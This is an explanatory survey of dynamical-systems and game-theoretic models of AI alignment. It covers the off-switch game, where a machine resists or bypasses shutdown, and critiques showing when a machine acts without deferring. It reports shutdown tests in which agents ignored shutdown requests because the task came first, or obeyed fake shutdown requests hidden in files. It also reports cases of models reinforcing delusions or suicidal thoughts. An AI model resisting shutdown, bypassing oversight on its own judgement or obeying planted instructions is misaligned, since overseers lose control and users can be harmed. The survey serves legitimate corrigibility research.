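# Dynamical systems and game theory as tools for AI alignment questions

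## What these models are and which alignment questions they have been used on

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what the people responsible for it intend, and keep doing so. Researchers mostly study it by training models and testing them for faults. But some alignment questions concern how people and machines affect one another, or how a quantity changes over many rounds of training or use. Researchers have studied these with mathematics borrowed from biology, economics and engineering. Dynamical systems theory describes how quantities change over time. Game theory describes choices whose results depend on what others choose. Systems-theoretic analysis, which comes from safety engineering, maps who controls what in an organisation and often needs no equations.

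### Why one test of one model is not enough

The definition above doesn't specify whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers disagree about which object to align as well as which properties it should have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, explains that much current research in practice takes alignment to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still largely don't understand what goals or values today's systems have, if any.

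One can test a model's behaviour by asking it questions and judging the answers. This finds many faults but works badly when several systems work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, that every AI agent in a group can pass its own safety evaluation while the group still fails. Such failures need time to emerge, spread and grow, so a question-and-answer test generally misses them. They propose putting all the agents in a sealed-off environment and letting them interact over many rounds.

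Even a single, simple system can cause trouble when it is used repeatedly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) takes an example from work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on software that predicts where crime will happen. A police force sends more officers to the district with the higher prediction. The officers observe more crime there because more of them are present, and the software then learns from their records and raises its prediction again. Ensign and colleagues showed that this process can become a runaway feedback loop even when the records are accurate wherever the police go. An inspector who checked the records one district at a time would find nothing false, because the problem comes from the feedback between predictions and patrols.

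Großmann concludes from cases like this that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, and that solving it would not make society safe. A narrower claim is enough to justify modelling, which is that some failures belong to a whole sequence or group and can't be studied without describing it.

### States, loops and a threshold

A dynamical system is a set of quantities with a rule that determines their next values from their current ones. Its state is the values of those quantities at one moment. An AI agent that reads its last output before writing the next one fits this definition. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) models such an agent with the rule *a*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*a*ₜ), where the state *a*ₜ is a piece of text. One can then ask whether the text settles down, oscillates or keeps changing without settling into a pattern.

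An invented example with a single number shows the main ideas. Suppose a company trains each version of a model partly on outputs of the version before. It measures a misbehaviour rate, the share of test tasks on which the model does something nobody intended. New faults add 0.02 to the rate each time, and some multiple *g* of the old rate carries over through the training data:

next rate = 0.02 + *g* × present rate

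If *g* = 0.8 and the first model has a rate of zero, the next four versions have rates of 0.02, 0.036, 0.049 and 0.059. If the first model has a rate of 0.30, the rate falls to 0.26, then 0.228, then 0.202. Both sequences approach 0.10. At 0.10 the rule gives 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, so the rate stays the same. A state that the rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point.

This fixed point is also stable, which means that the system returns to it after a small push. Each new version's misbehavior rate is 0.8 times as far from 0.10 as the previous version's, so the distance halves about every three versions. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which the system moves from nearby starting points, and 0.10 is one. An attractor isn't necessarily a good state, since a model that misbehaves on a tenth of its tasks may be useless to the company.

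With *g* = 1.1, the rate rises from zero to 0.02, 0.042, 0.066 and 0.093, by larger and larger steps. It reaches about 0.32 after ten versions and passes 1 at the nineteenth. A share cannot exceed 1, so the rule has stopped applying by then, and a real company would presumably have changed its training long before. The equation still has a fixed point, at −0.2, but a misbehaviour rate cannot be negative, and nearby rates move away from this point.

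The long-run behaviour changes in kind at *g* = 1, the threshold between the two cases. Below it, the rate approaches 0.02 ÷ (1 − *g*), which is 0.10 when *g* is 0.8, 0.20 when *g* is 0.9 and 0.40 when *g* is 0.95. (From 0.98 upwards that level is 1 or more, so this very simple rule breaks down slightly before its own threshold.) The 0.02 affects how high the rate settles, but not whether it settles. The first trained version has a rate of 0.02 in both cases, so the company cannot find out by testing that version alone whether the rate will settle. It would have to measure *g*, which requires at least two versions.

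The carry-over from version to version is a feedback loop, in which a change in a quantity has effects that eventually alter that same quantity. Åström and Murray (2006) explain in a control engineering textbook that when two systems influence each other, ordinary reasoning about cause and effect becomes circular, so one has to analyse the systems as a whole.

Engineers distinguish reinforcing loops, which amplify a change, from balancing loops, which dampen it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recommends asking whether the system converges, and to what, rather than assuming that reinforcing loops are dangerous and balancing loops are safe. In the example, the loop is reinforcing at *g* = 0.8, but the rate still settles. A balancing loop can also misbehave, as Åström and Murray show with a thermostat. Because a heating system responds late, a thermostat that waits until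 the room reaches the right temperature will overshoot, so a good one switches the heater off early.

Thresholds of this sort also appear in published models of people and AI. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), people and an AI system repeatedly report their beliefs to one another and treat what comes back to them as fresh evidence. A number computed from how much each trusts the others plays the role of *g*. When it exceeds 1, at least one participant's belief in the model is certain never to converge on the truth. With a hundred people and one AI system, this happens if each side gives the other's reports more than a tenth of full weight.

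The misbehaviour example is a toy model, which is deliberately simplified to show how a mechanism works, not to forecast. Its numbers are invented. Calibration, which means setting a model's parameters from measurements, would bring it closer to a forecast, but only if the rule itself were roughly right. Writing down even a toy model is useful because it makes assumptions explicit, so people can dispute them. Hendrycks (2025), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, observes that most people already think about AI risk through models, largely implicit ones. For example, someone who expects faults to "snowball" has assumed that *g* is above 1.

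### Games, and who moves first

When people or systems make choices that depend on what the others are likely to do, the usual tool is a game. This kind of model specifies the players, the moves open to each, what each knows, and the payoff each gets from every combination of moves. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest type, the matrix game, in which two players decide at the same time and a table lists the outcomes.

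In an invented example, an auditor decides how thoroughly to check an AI product, and its developer decides how carefully to build it. The auditor's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Developer builds carefully | Developer rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks thoroughly | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Auditor checks lightly | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |

The effort of a thorough check lowers the auditor's payoff by one point, and a rushed product lowers it by three. The developer gains by rushing only if the check is light.

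An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player gains by changing only their own. Whatever the developer does, the auditor scores one point more with a light check (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). If the check is light, the developer scores more by rushing (4 instead of 3). The only equilibrium is therefore a rushed product with a light check. The auditor gets only 1 point there, so an equilibrium, like an attractor, can be undesirable.

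Suppose instead that the auditor moves first and announces a policy it cannot reverse. If it commits to thorough checks, the developer does best by working carefully (a payoff of 2, against 0 for rushing), and the auditor gets 3. If it commits to light checks, the developer rushes and the auditor gets 1. The auditor therefore commits to thorough checks. This is called leader–follower play, or Stackelberg play after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader commits to a move, anticipating that the follower will observe it and choose the best response. In symbols, the leader picks the move *x* that maximises *u*(*x*, *r*(*x*)), where *u* is the leader's payoff and *r*(*x*) is the follower's best response to *x*.

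The result holds only if the auditor cannot back out of its commitment. Once the developer has built the product carefully, the auditor would gain a point by skimping on the check, and a developer who foresees this will rush. A smaller problem is that when two responses are equally good for the follower, the modeller has to specify which one it picks. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) adopts the common rule that the follower picks the one the leader prefers, which seems optimistic when the follower is the party being inspected.

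Which player counts as the leader in a game about AI is a matter of judgement. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), the companies that provide AI systems lead because they release a system with fixed parameters, and the user follows because they can adapt. A model with only one round of play may also be inadequate. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, argue that alignment can't be treated as a target fixed at training time once systems interact repeatedly with people and with one another, because preferences and incentives change. They also caution that game-theoretic guarantees hold only under stated assumptions, and are firmer for learning from human preferences than for long-term social change.

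### When successful strategies spread

Evolutionary game theory joins the two kinds of model. It drops the calculating player and follows the shares of a large population that use each strategy. For two strategies, A and B, let *p* be the share that uses A, and let *u*(A) and *u*(B) be the average payoffs. The replicator equation is

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*u*(A) − *u*(B))

The left side is the rate at which A's share changes. On the right, *p* appears because A spreads from those who already use it, so a strategy with no users cannot grow, however high its payoff would be. The factor 1 − *p* is the share not yet using A, so growth slows as A takes over. The sign of the payoff difference determines whether A's share grows or shrinks, and its size, together with the other two factors, determines how fast. For a given payoff difference, the share changes fastest when the population is evenly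 split.

The equation follows from a simpler assumption, that a strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over the population average. That average is *p* *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) *u*(B), so A's lead over it is (1 − *p*)(*u*(A) − *u*(B)). Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983, according to the *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025). The equation doesn't require genes, and *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) derives it from people who copy better-performing actions with a probability proportional to the gain they expect. In alignment research, the process is often selection in a broad sense, meaning anything, including training, that makes some behaviours more common because of their results.

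Payoffs usually depend on *p*. Suppose software agents use one of two message formats and gain points only when they meet a partner with the same format, 3 for A and 2 for B. Then *u*(A) = 3*p*, *u*(B) = 2(1 − *p*), and the difference is 5*p* − 2, which is zero at *p* = 0.4. This fixed point is unstable. Format A takes over if *p* starts at 0.41 and dies out if *p* starts at 0.39, although everyone would be better off with A. The two attractors are *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, and the starting state determines which one the population reaches, whereas a parameter determined the outcome in the misbehaviour example.

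Both end points are also equilibria of the underlying game. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* reviews the general theorem that every symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players use the same strategy) is a fixed point of the replicator equation. The converse is false, because even if A beats B at every value of *p*, an all-B population stays where it is when there are no A players to copy. The equation can change the shares of existing strategies but cannot add new ones, which is a serious restriction when modelling AI systems that may find new strategies.

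### Maps of control

All of these models need numbers, or at least payoffs that one can rank, and these may not be available for a whole company or regulatory system. A systems-theoretic analysis instead starts from the feedback loop used in control engineering. In Åström and Murray's account, a controller senses what a system is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, works out a correction and acts. The analyst draws this loop for every person, team, agency and machine that controls another, then marks the actions each can take and the feedback each receives.

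For the auditor and the developer, the map would show the auditor's power to block a release, the test reports the developer sends back, and perhaps a minister who appoints the auditor. The analyst then asks how each arrow could fail. If test reports arrive every three months and the developer releases a new version every two weeks, the auditor rules on versions that have already been replaced. This problem is visible on the map even though no component has failed. Because accidents can happen this way, Hendrycks treats systemic accident models as a separate family from methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the components that failed. The analysis produces a list of places where control could fail, but no growth rate, threshold or probability.

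Researchers have used all of these tools to study alignment. The nine questions below start with one person and one machine and end with entire societies.

| Question | Type of model |
|---|---|
| Will a machine let a person switch it off? | Game between a person and a machine that is unsure what the person wants |
| Can an exchange between a person and an AI be kept out of unsafe states? | Control theory: a dynamical system with a set of safe states |
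| Does a system that learns from people change what they want? | Dynamical system whose state includes the person's preferences |
| Can a weaker judge rely on stronger AI systems that argue against each other? | Game between two debaters before a judge |
| Does reinforcement learning make models seek reward? | Equations for how traits spread during training |
| What would evolution favour among AI systems that design their successors? | Evolutionary model of selection among designs |
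| Will oversight keep pace with AI that builds AI? | Calibrated dynamical system of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour |
| How much safety do competing developers choose? | Race game between developers |
| Where can control fail in a whole organisation or society? | Systems-theoretic map of controllers, actions and feedback |

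## Will a machine let a person switch it off? The off-switch game

A machine that maximises a fixed score has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't add to its score once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction, which includes letting people shut it down.

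One approach, which Soares and colleagues tried in 2015, is to adjust the score so that the machine loses nothing by being shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this can at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The paper proposes leaving the machine unsure what it should maximise, so that a person's wish to stop it becomes useful information.

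### A payoff that only the person knows

The same four researchers had published the general framework earlier that year in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The framework builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique that infers people's goals from their behaviour. That technique assumes that people do tasks efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

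Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a person and a machine. At each step, both choose an action and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Its goal throughout is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

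In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the machine initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A person who ignored the effect on the machine's choice would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine would infer a liking for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the machine can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the machine's. This teaching follows from the shared payoff and doesn't have to be programmed.

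Finding the best strategies for larger games takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a method that is exponentially faster and doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational.

### Why an uncertain machine waits

The off-switch game reduces all this to a single decision. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it, for a payoff of *U*, or switch the machine off, for a payoff of 0. The person knows *U*, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it, which is all game theorists mean by what the machine "believes".

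Like much of game theory, the main theorem assumes rationality, which here means that the person allows the action whenever *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because the person replaces every negative outcome with 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. It is worth strictly more than either if the machine gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to its being negative.

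This works only if the person's decision depends on *U*. A machine gains nothing by exposing itself to lightning, because lightning would stop good and bad actions alike.

In an invented example, the machine believes that its action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose that the person decides correctly only with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

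0.8 × 10 × *p* − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 4

This is more than 4 only if *p* exceeds 2/3. If the person is less reliable than that, the machine acts without waiting because it estimates that doing so is better for the person.

The person has to be more reliable as the machine becomes more confident. If *q* is the probability that the action is harmful, the machine waits only when *p* exceeds (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). (This holds for *q* below 1/3. Above that, acting is worth less than switching off.)

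| Probability of harm, *q* | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Accuracy above which the machine waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 8 | 66.7% |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90.5% |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | None |

Someone who is right nine times out of ten can stop the machine when *q* is 0.20 but not when it is 0.05. In the last row the machine is certain, and even a person who is always right only makes it indifferent between waiting and acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if a machine is certain of the person's preferences, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. It isn't always bad if a person can't switch the machine off. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool probably shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

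The model of human error in "The Off-Switch Game" is more favorable to the person, because mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the person allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time, so waiting is worth about 7 in the example.

A designer could strengthen the machine's incentive to let a person switch it off by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations of the off-switch game, this made the machine more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

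### When the machine is wrong about what people want

The theorem also assumes that the machine's model of the person's preferences is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the programmers may have made a mistake. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is always worth 1. With probability 0.1 the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. The person then loses 50 points in 5% of cases. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they do.

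Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying it gains nothing. If the programmers hard-code obedience to that one instruction, the person can order the safe alternative and then order a shutdown if the machine disobeys. A working machine then yields 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the instruction takes effect. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify by itself, in a machine with no incentive to remove or ignore it.

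In a comment on the essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), Adam Gleave responded that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is true, but people want an off switch precisely for when they have implemented something else wrongly. Carey's objection therefore makes the theorem much less reassuring in practice.

The proof itself stands, because Carey changes one of its assumptions and finds no fault in its steps.

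The argument about fully updated deference applies even to a machine without bugs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others point out that a machine defers only while it has something to learn from the person. Suppose the machine in the worked example could find out some other way, such as by reading the person's messages, whether its action is worth +10 or −20. Disabling its switch, finding out and then deciding would be worth 8, which is as good as waiting for a perfect judge and better than waiting for a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the machine can learn only from the person's decision.

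Defenders of the approach reply that by then the machine would have learned what the person wants, so its refusal to wait would do no harm. This seems right if the machine gave some probability to the person's true preferences at the start. If it gave them none, it could observe the person indefinitely, become confident of a wrong answer and treat an order to stop as a mistake. Gleave's example is a machine so confident that you love vanilla ice cream that it disregards your request for chocolate. The objection then becomes a version of Carey's, but it covers many more errors than a mistyped sign, because nobody knows how to specify a starting distribution that is sure to include what people want.

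Even a machine with the right starting distribution can misread an answer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant that might book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting for her answer is worth 40.5 if the assistant always hears it correctly. If it mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. Neth adds that a machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases may refuse even free information, because information can mislead.

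Freedman and Gleave show that the result also depends on the game having only one round. Their example has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The machine proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The machine correctly concludes that this action is bad, but stays on to propose the other one. The problem disappears if the person can also answer "wait", because an order to shut down then implies that no other action is worth taking.

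### When the machine has a goal of its own

All these cases assume a machine that tries to maximise the person's payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a machine is a difficult open problem.

Suppose that, in the worked example, training has given the machine a bonus of *b* points for completing its task, in addition to the person's payoff. Acting is now worth 4 + *b*, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.8 × (10 + *b*), or 8 + 0.8*b*. Acting is better once *b* is above 20. Even the harmful outcome then has a positive value for the machine, so no correction by the person could improve its score, however unsure it is about what the person wants.

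A fair defence of the theorem is that the game is a proposal for how to build machines and doesn't describe the ones that current training produces. But someone still has to give the machine the shared goal, which is the hardest part of the work.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It still assumes that the person and the machine share a payoff, the person is rational, asking the person doesn't reduce the payoff, and the game lasts one round.

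In their main example a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The machine has some code that works properly on just one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
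|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the machine runs the older code at once and waits only when it has the newer code. The person can then infer from any request that the code is new, and again allows it only on version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best any pair of strategies can achieve. The machine bypasses the off switch half the time, although the person is rational and both want the same thing.

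The machine can always wait without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the person more information can even make the machine wait less.

Communication can have the same effect. If the machine has enough messages to report everything it sees, it can again always wait without loss. But with only a few messages, it may wait less often than it would with none. Suppose the machine may face any of three situations. Two are rare, and in these a wrong decision is very bad and the right one depends on what the person knows. The third is common and less is at stake. With no messages, the machine always waits, and the person allows the action only when it would be good in all three situations. With two messages, the machine does best to use them to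 tell the rare situations apart. If it waited in the common situation, it would have to send a message that the person associates with a rare one, so it acts there without asking. With a third message, it can always wait again.

Garber and colleagues prove that a single extra message can cut the probability of waiting from 1 to as close to zero as one likes. (With the payoffs printed in their proof, always waiting is actually just as good when there are two messages. Changing the numerators for the common situation from −1, −1, 1 and 10 to −2, −2, 3 and 10 breaks the tie, so the result survives.)

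In these games the machine avoids the switch because doing so raises the person's payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this may still be a problem, because a payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

### Making deference part of the goal

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to secure corrigibility without relying on the machine's uncertainty. Nayebi proves that, across a broad class of decision problems, no single reward function can meet all five of the criteria for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out. Nayebi instead gives the machine five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. Such a machine is provably corrigible in a single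 round of the partially observable game. A drawback is that in the file-deletion example, a machine that put deference first would presumably always wait and average 1 instead of 7/4.

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives reasons to expect difficulty with more ordinary goals. Its theorems show that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) relaxes the requirements by demanding good shutdown behaviour only in specified circumstances and allowing a machine to encourage its own shutdown, which may be desirable if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

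Other researchers have extended the game. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine chooses between acting and asking over many steps, and the off-switch game is a special case. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), both sides have private information, and asking and overseeing each carry a penalty. In the worked example, waiting for a perfect judge scores 4 points more than acting, so the machine should act without asking if the penalties for asking and overseeing total more than 4 points.

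### Shutdown tests on current models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether current AI agents stop when told to. They inserted a shutdown request partway through records of agents doing programming work and observed how a model responded. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six versions of the request at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

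The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one programming benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark. Without the signature check, non-compliance was higher in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On the second benchmark, it rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read, which the agents should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

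None of this confirms or refutes the theorem, which is about a machine that maximises the person's payoff, is unsure what that payoff is, and treats the person's decision as evidence about it. Nobody has shown that these models work like that machine. Neth notes that no part of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. A model that stops may simply have learned in training to follow this kind of instruction.

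The tests are more informative about the theorem's assumptions. A model that doubts where a request came from is like the hotel assistant that may have misheard, and the lower rates with a signature check fit that comparison, although those runs also differed in other ways. But doubt doesn't explain everything. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature, and in about a quarter the stated reason was that the task came first. That looks more like the completion bonus than uncertainty about what the person wants, though Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motivation. A direct test of the theorem would vary how sure a model is of the person's wishes and how reliable the person is, and check whether the model stops deferring near the predicted threshold.

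## Can an exchange between a person and an AI be kept out of unsafe states? Control theory

The off-switch game centers on a single decision, but people often exchange dozens of messages with an AI system, and these exchanges can go wrong gradually. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, is the study of how to steer a changing system. Engineers use part of it to keep aircraft and cars out of dangerous states, and some researchers now want to do the same for conversations.

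### Each reply becomes part of the next input

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a conversation, the user adds a message after each reply, and the model continues from the whole text. The conversation is therefore a dynamical system whose state is the whole text, which both the user and the model change by adding to it.

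A safe first reply is weak evidence that the hundredth will be safe. In a hypothetical example, a model gives an unsafe reply one time in 1,000 if its previous reply was safe, and 99 times in 100 if its previous reply was unsafe. The first reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, and the hundredth has about a 6.1% chance. Testing only first replies would underestimate the risk at the hundredth reply by a factor of about 60. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that much safety evaluation still scores each turn separately, although attackers exploit the conversation's history.

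### Where long conversations end up

In the May 2025 system card (a published test report) for its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of the model. Researchers gave the copies only an open-ended prompt, such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most were exchanging spiritual phrases, Sanskrit, emoji or empty space. In a set of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without intentional training.

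An attractor should draw in conversations from different starting points, and there is some evidence that this one did. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. But the outcome also depended on the set-up. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase.

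Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the model has a bias towards such topics that is too small to notice in one reply but grows as each copy builds on the other's output. This growth is like a carry-over above 1 in the misbehaviour example. Models with other biases do end up elsewhere, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

Anthropic ran 200 such conversations per model for the Claude Mythos Preview system card of April 2026. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% and 57% of their conversations. 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end.

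Other companies' models settle into their own patterns. In the 2026 post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 kept revising a "Growth Contract" that neither could fill in. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) paired different models for 25 turns. Most conversations ended in a loop, with each model repeating the other's last output, but some never looped.

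The most systematic comparison is Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. When copies of one model debated each other, every model's replies started in the same region of this space, then moved towards a region specific to that model. The same happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs ended in similar places. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku shifted its partners' replies towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners.

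Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence. The score is the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own end points. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the average distance already includes both models' spreads, so the score is always above 1. Two models with identical end regions would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

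Runs of 20 or 30 turns also make it hard to tell an attractor from a passing phase. In the discussion of *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader raised this doubt about a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 said it had been a human all along. The researcher replied that the claim had appeared only once, in a small number of runs.

These end states are mostly harmless, and no person took part. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes worse cases, in which a human or another model played the user. In some conversations, the model reinforced delusions, supported social isolation or encouraged suicidal thoughts without anyone trying to make it do so. The researchers replayed the same user messages while limiting how far the model's internal activity could move from its usual assistant pattern, and this reduced the harmful behaviour. But the replayed messages stay the same whatever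 the model answers, so the test leaves out the model's effect on the user, which is half of the feedback loop.

### Safe sets and safety filters

Control engineers first specify the failure set, which contains every state that must not occur. For a car, this includes all collisions. Engineers then look for the safe set, the states from which the controller can always avoid failure. A car speeding towards stopped traffic may have left the safe set while it is still 50 metres away, because it can no longer brake in time. Reachability analysis is the mathematics of working out which states can lead to failure.

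Suppose a single number *x* measures how far a conversation has drifted from normal, in either direction. On its own, the drift grows by 20% per turn. The AI system can steer by an amount *u* of up to 0.3 either way, and the user's unpredictable messages add a disturbance *d* of up to 0.1 either way. The conversation fails if *x* goes above 2 or below −2.

next *x* = 1.2*x* + *u* + *d*

At *x* = 1, the drift would grow to 1.2. Full steering reduces this to 0.9, and the worst disturbance raises it back to 1.0, so the system can stay there indefinitely. At *x* = 1.1, the same calculation gives 1.32 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.12, then 1.144 on the next turn. The excess over 1 grows by 20% per turn, so *x* passes 2 on the thirteenth turn. The same holds for negative values, so the safe set runs from −1 to 1.

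At 1.1 the conversation is only slightly more than halfway to failure and nothing has visibly gone wrong, but the system can no longer guarantee that it will recover. It may still recover by luck, because full steering brings the conversation back from anywhere below 1.5 if the disturbances happen to be zero.

A safety filter lets the AI system do its ordinary work and checks each action before it takes effect. It allows any action that is certain to leave the state inside the safe set and replaces the others. In the example, this restricts the system only as it approaches the boundary:

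| Present drift, *x* | Steering that the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Anything from −0.3 to 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 to −0.06 |
| 1.0 | Only −0.3 |
| 1.1 | None, because no action is certain to work |

A filter that checked only whether the next state could be a failure would act too late. At *x* = 1.3, it would allow the system to steer by 0.3 in the wrong direction, since the next state can't exceed 1.96. But from 1.96, even full steering with no disturbance takes the state to 2.05 on the following turn.

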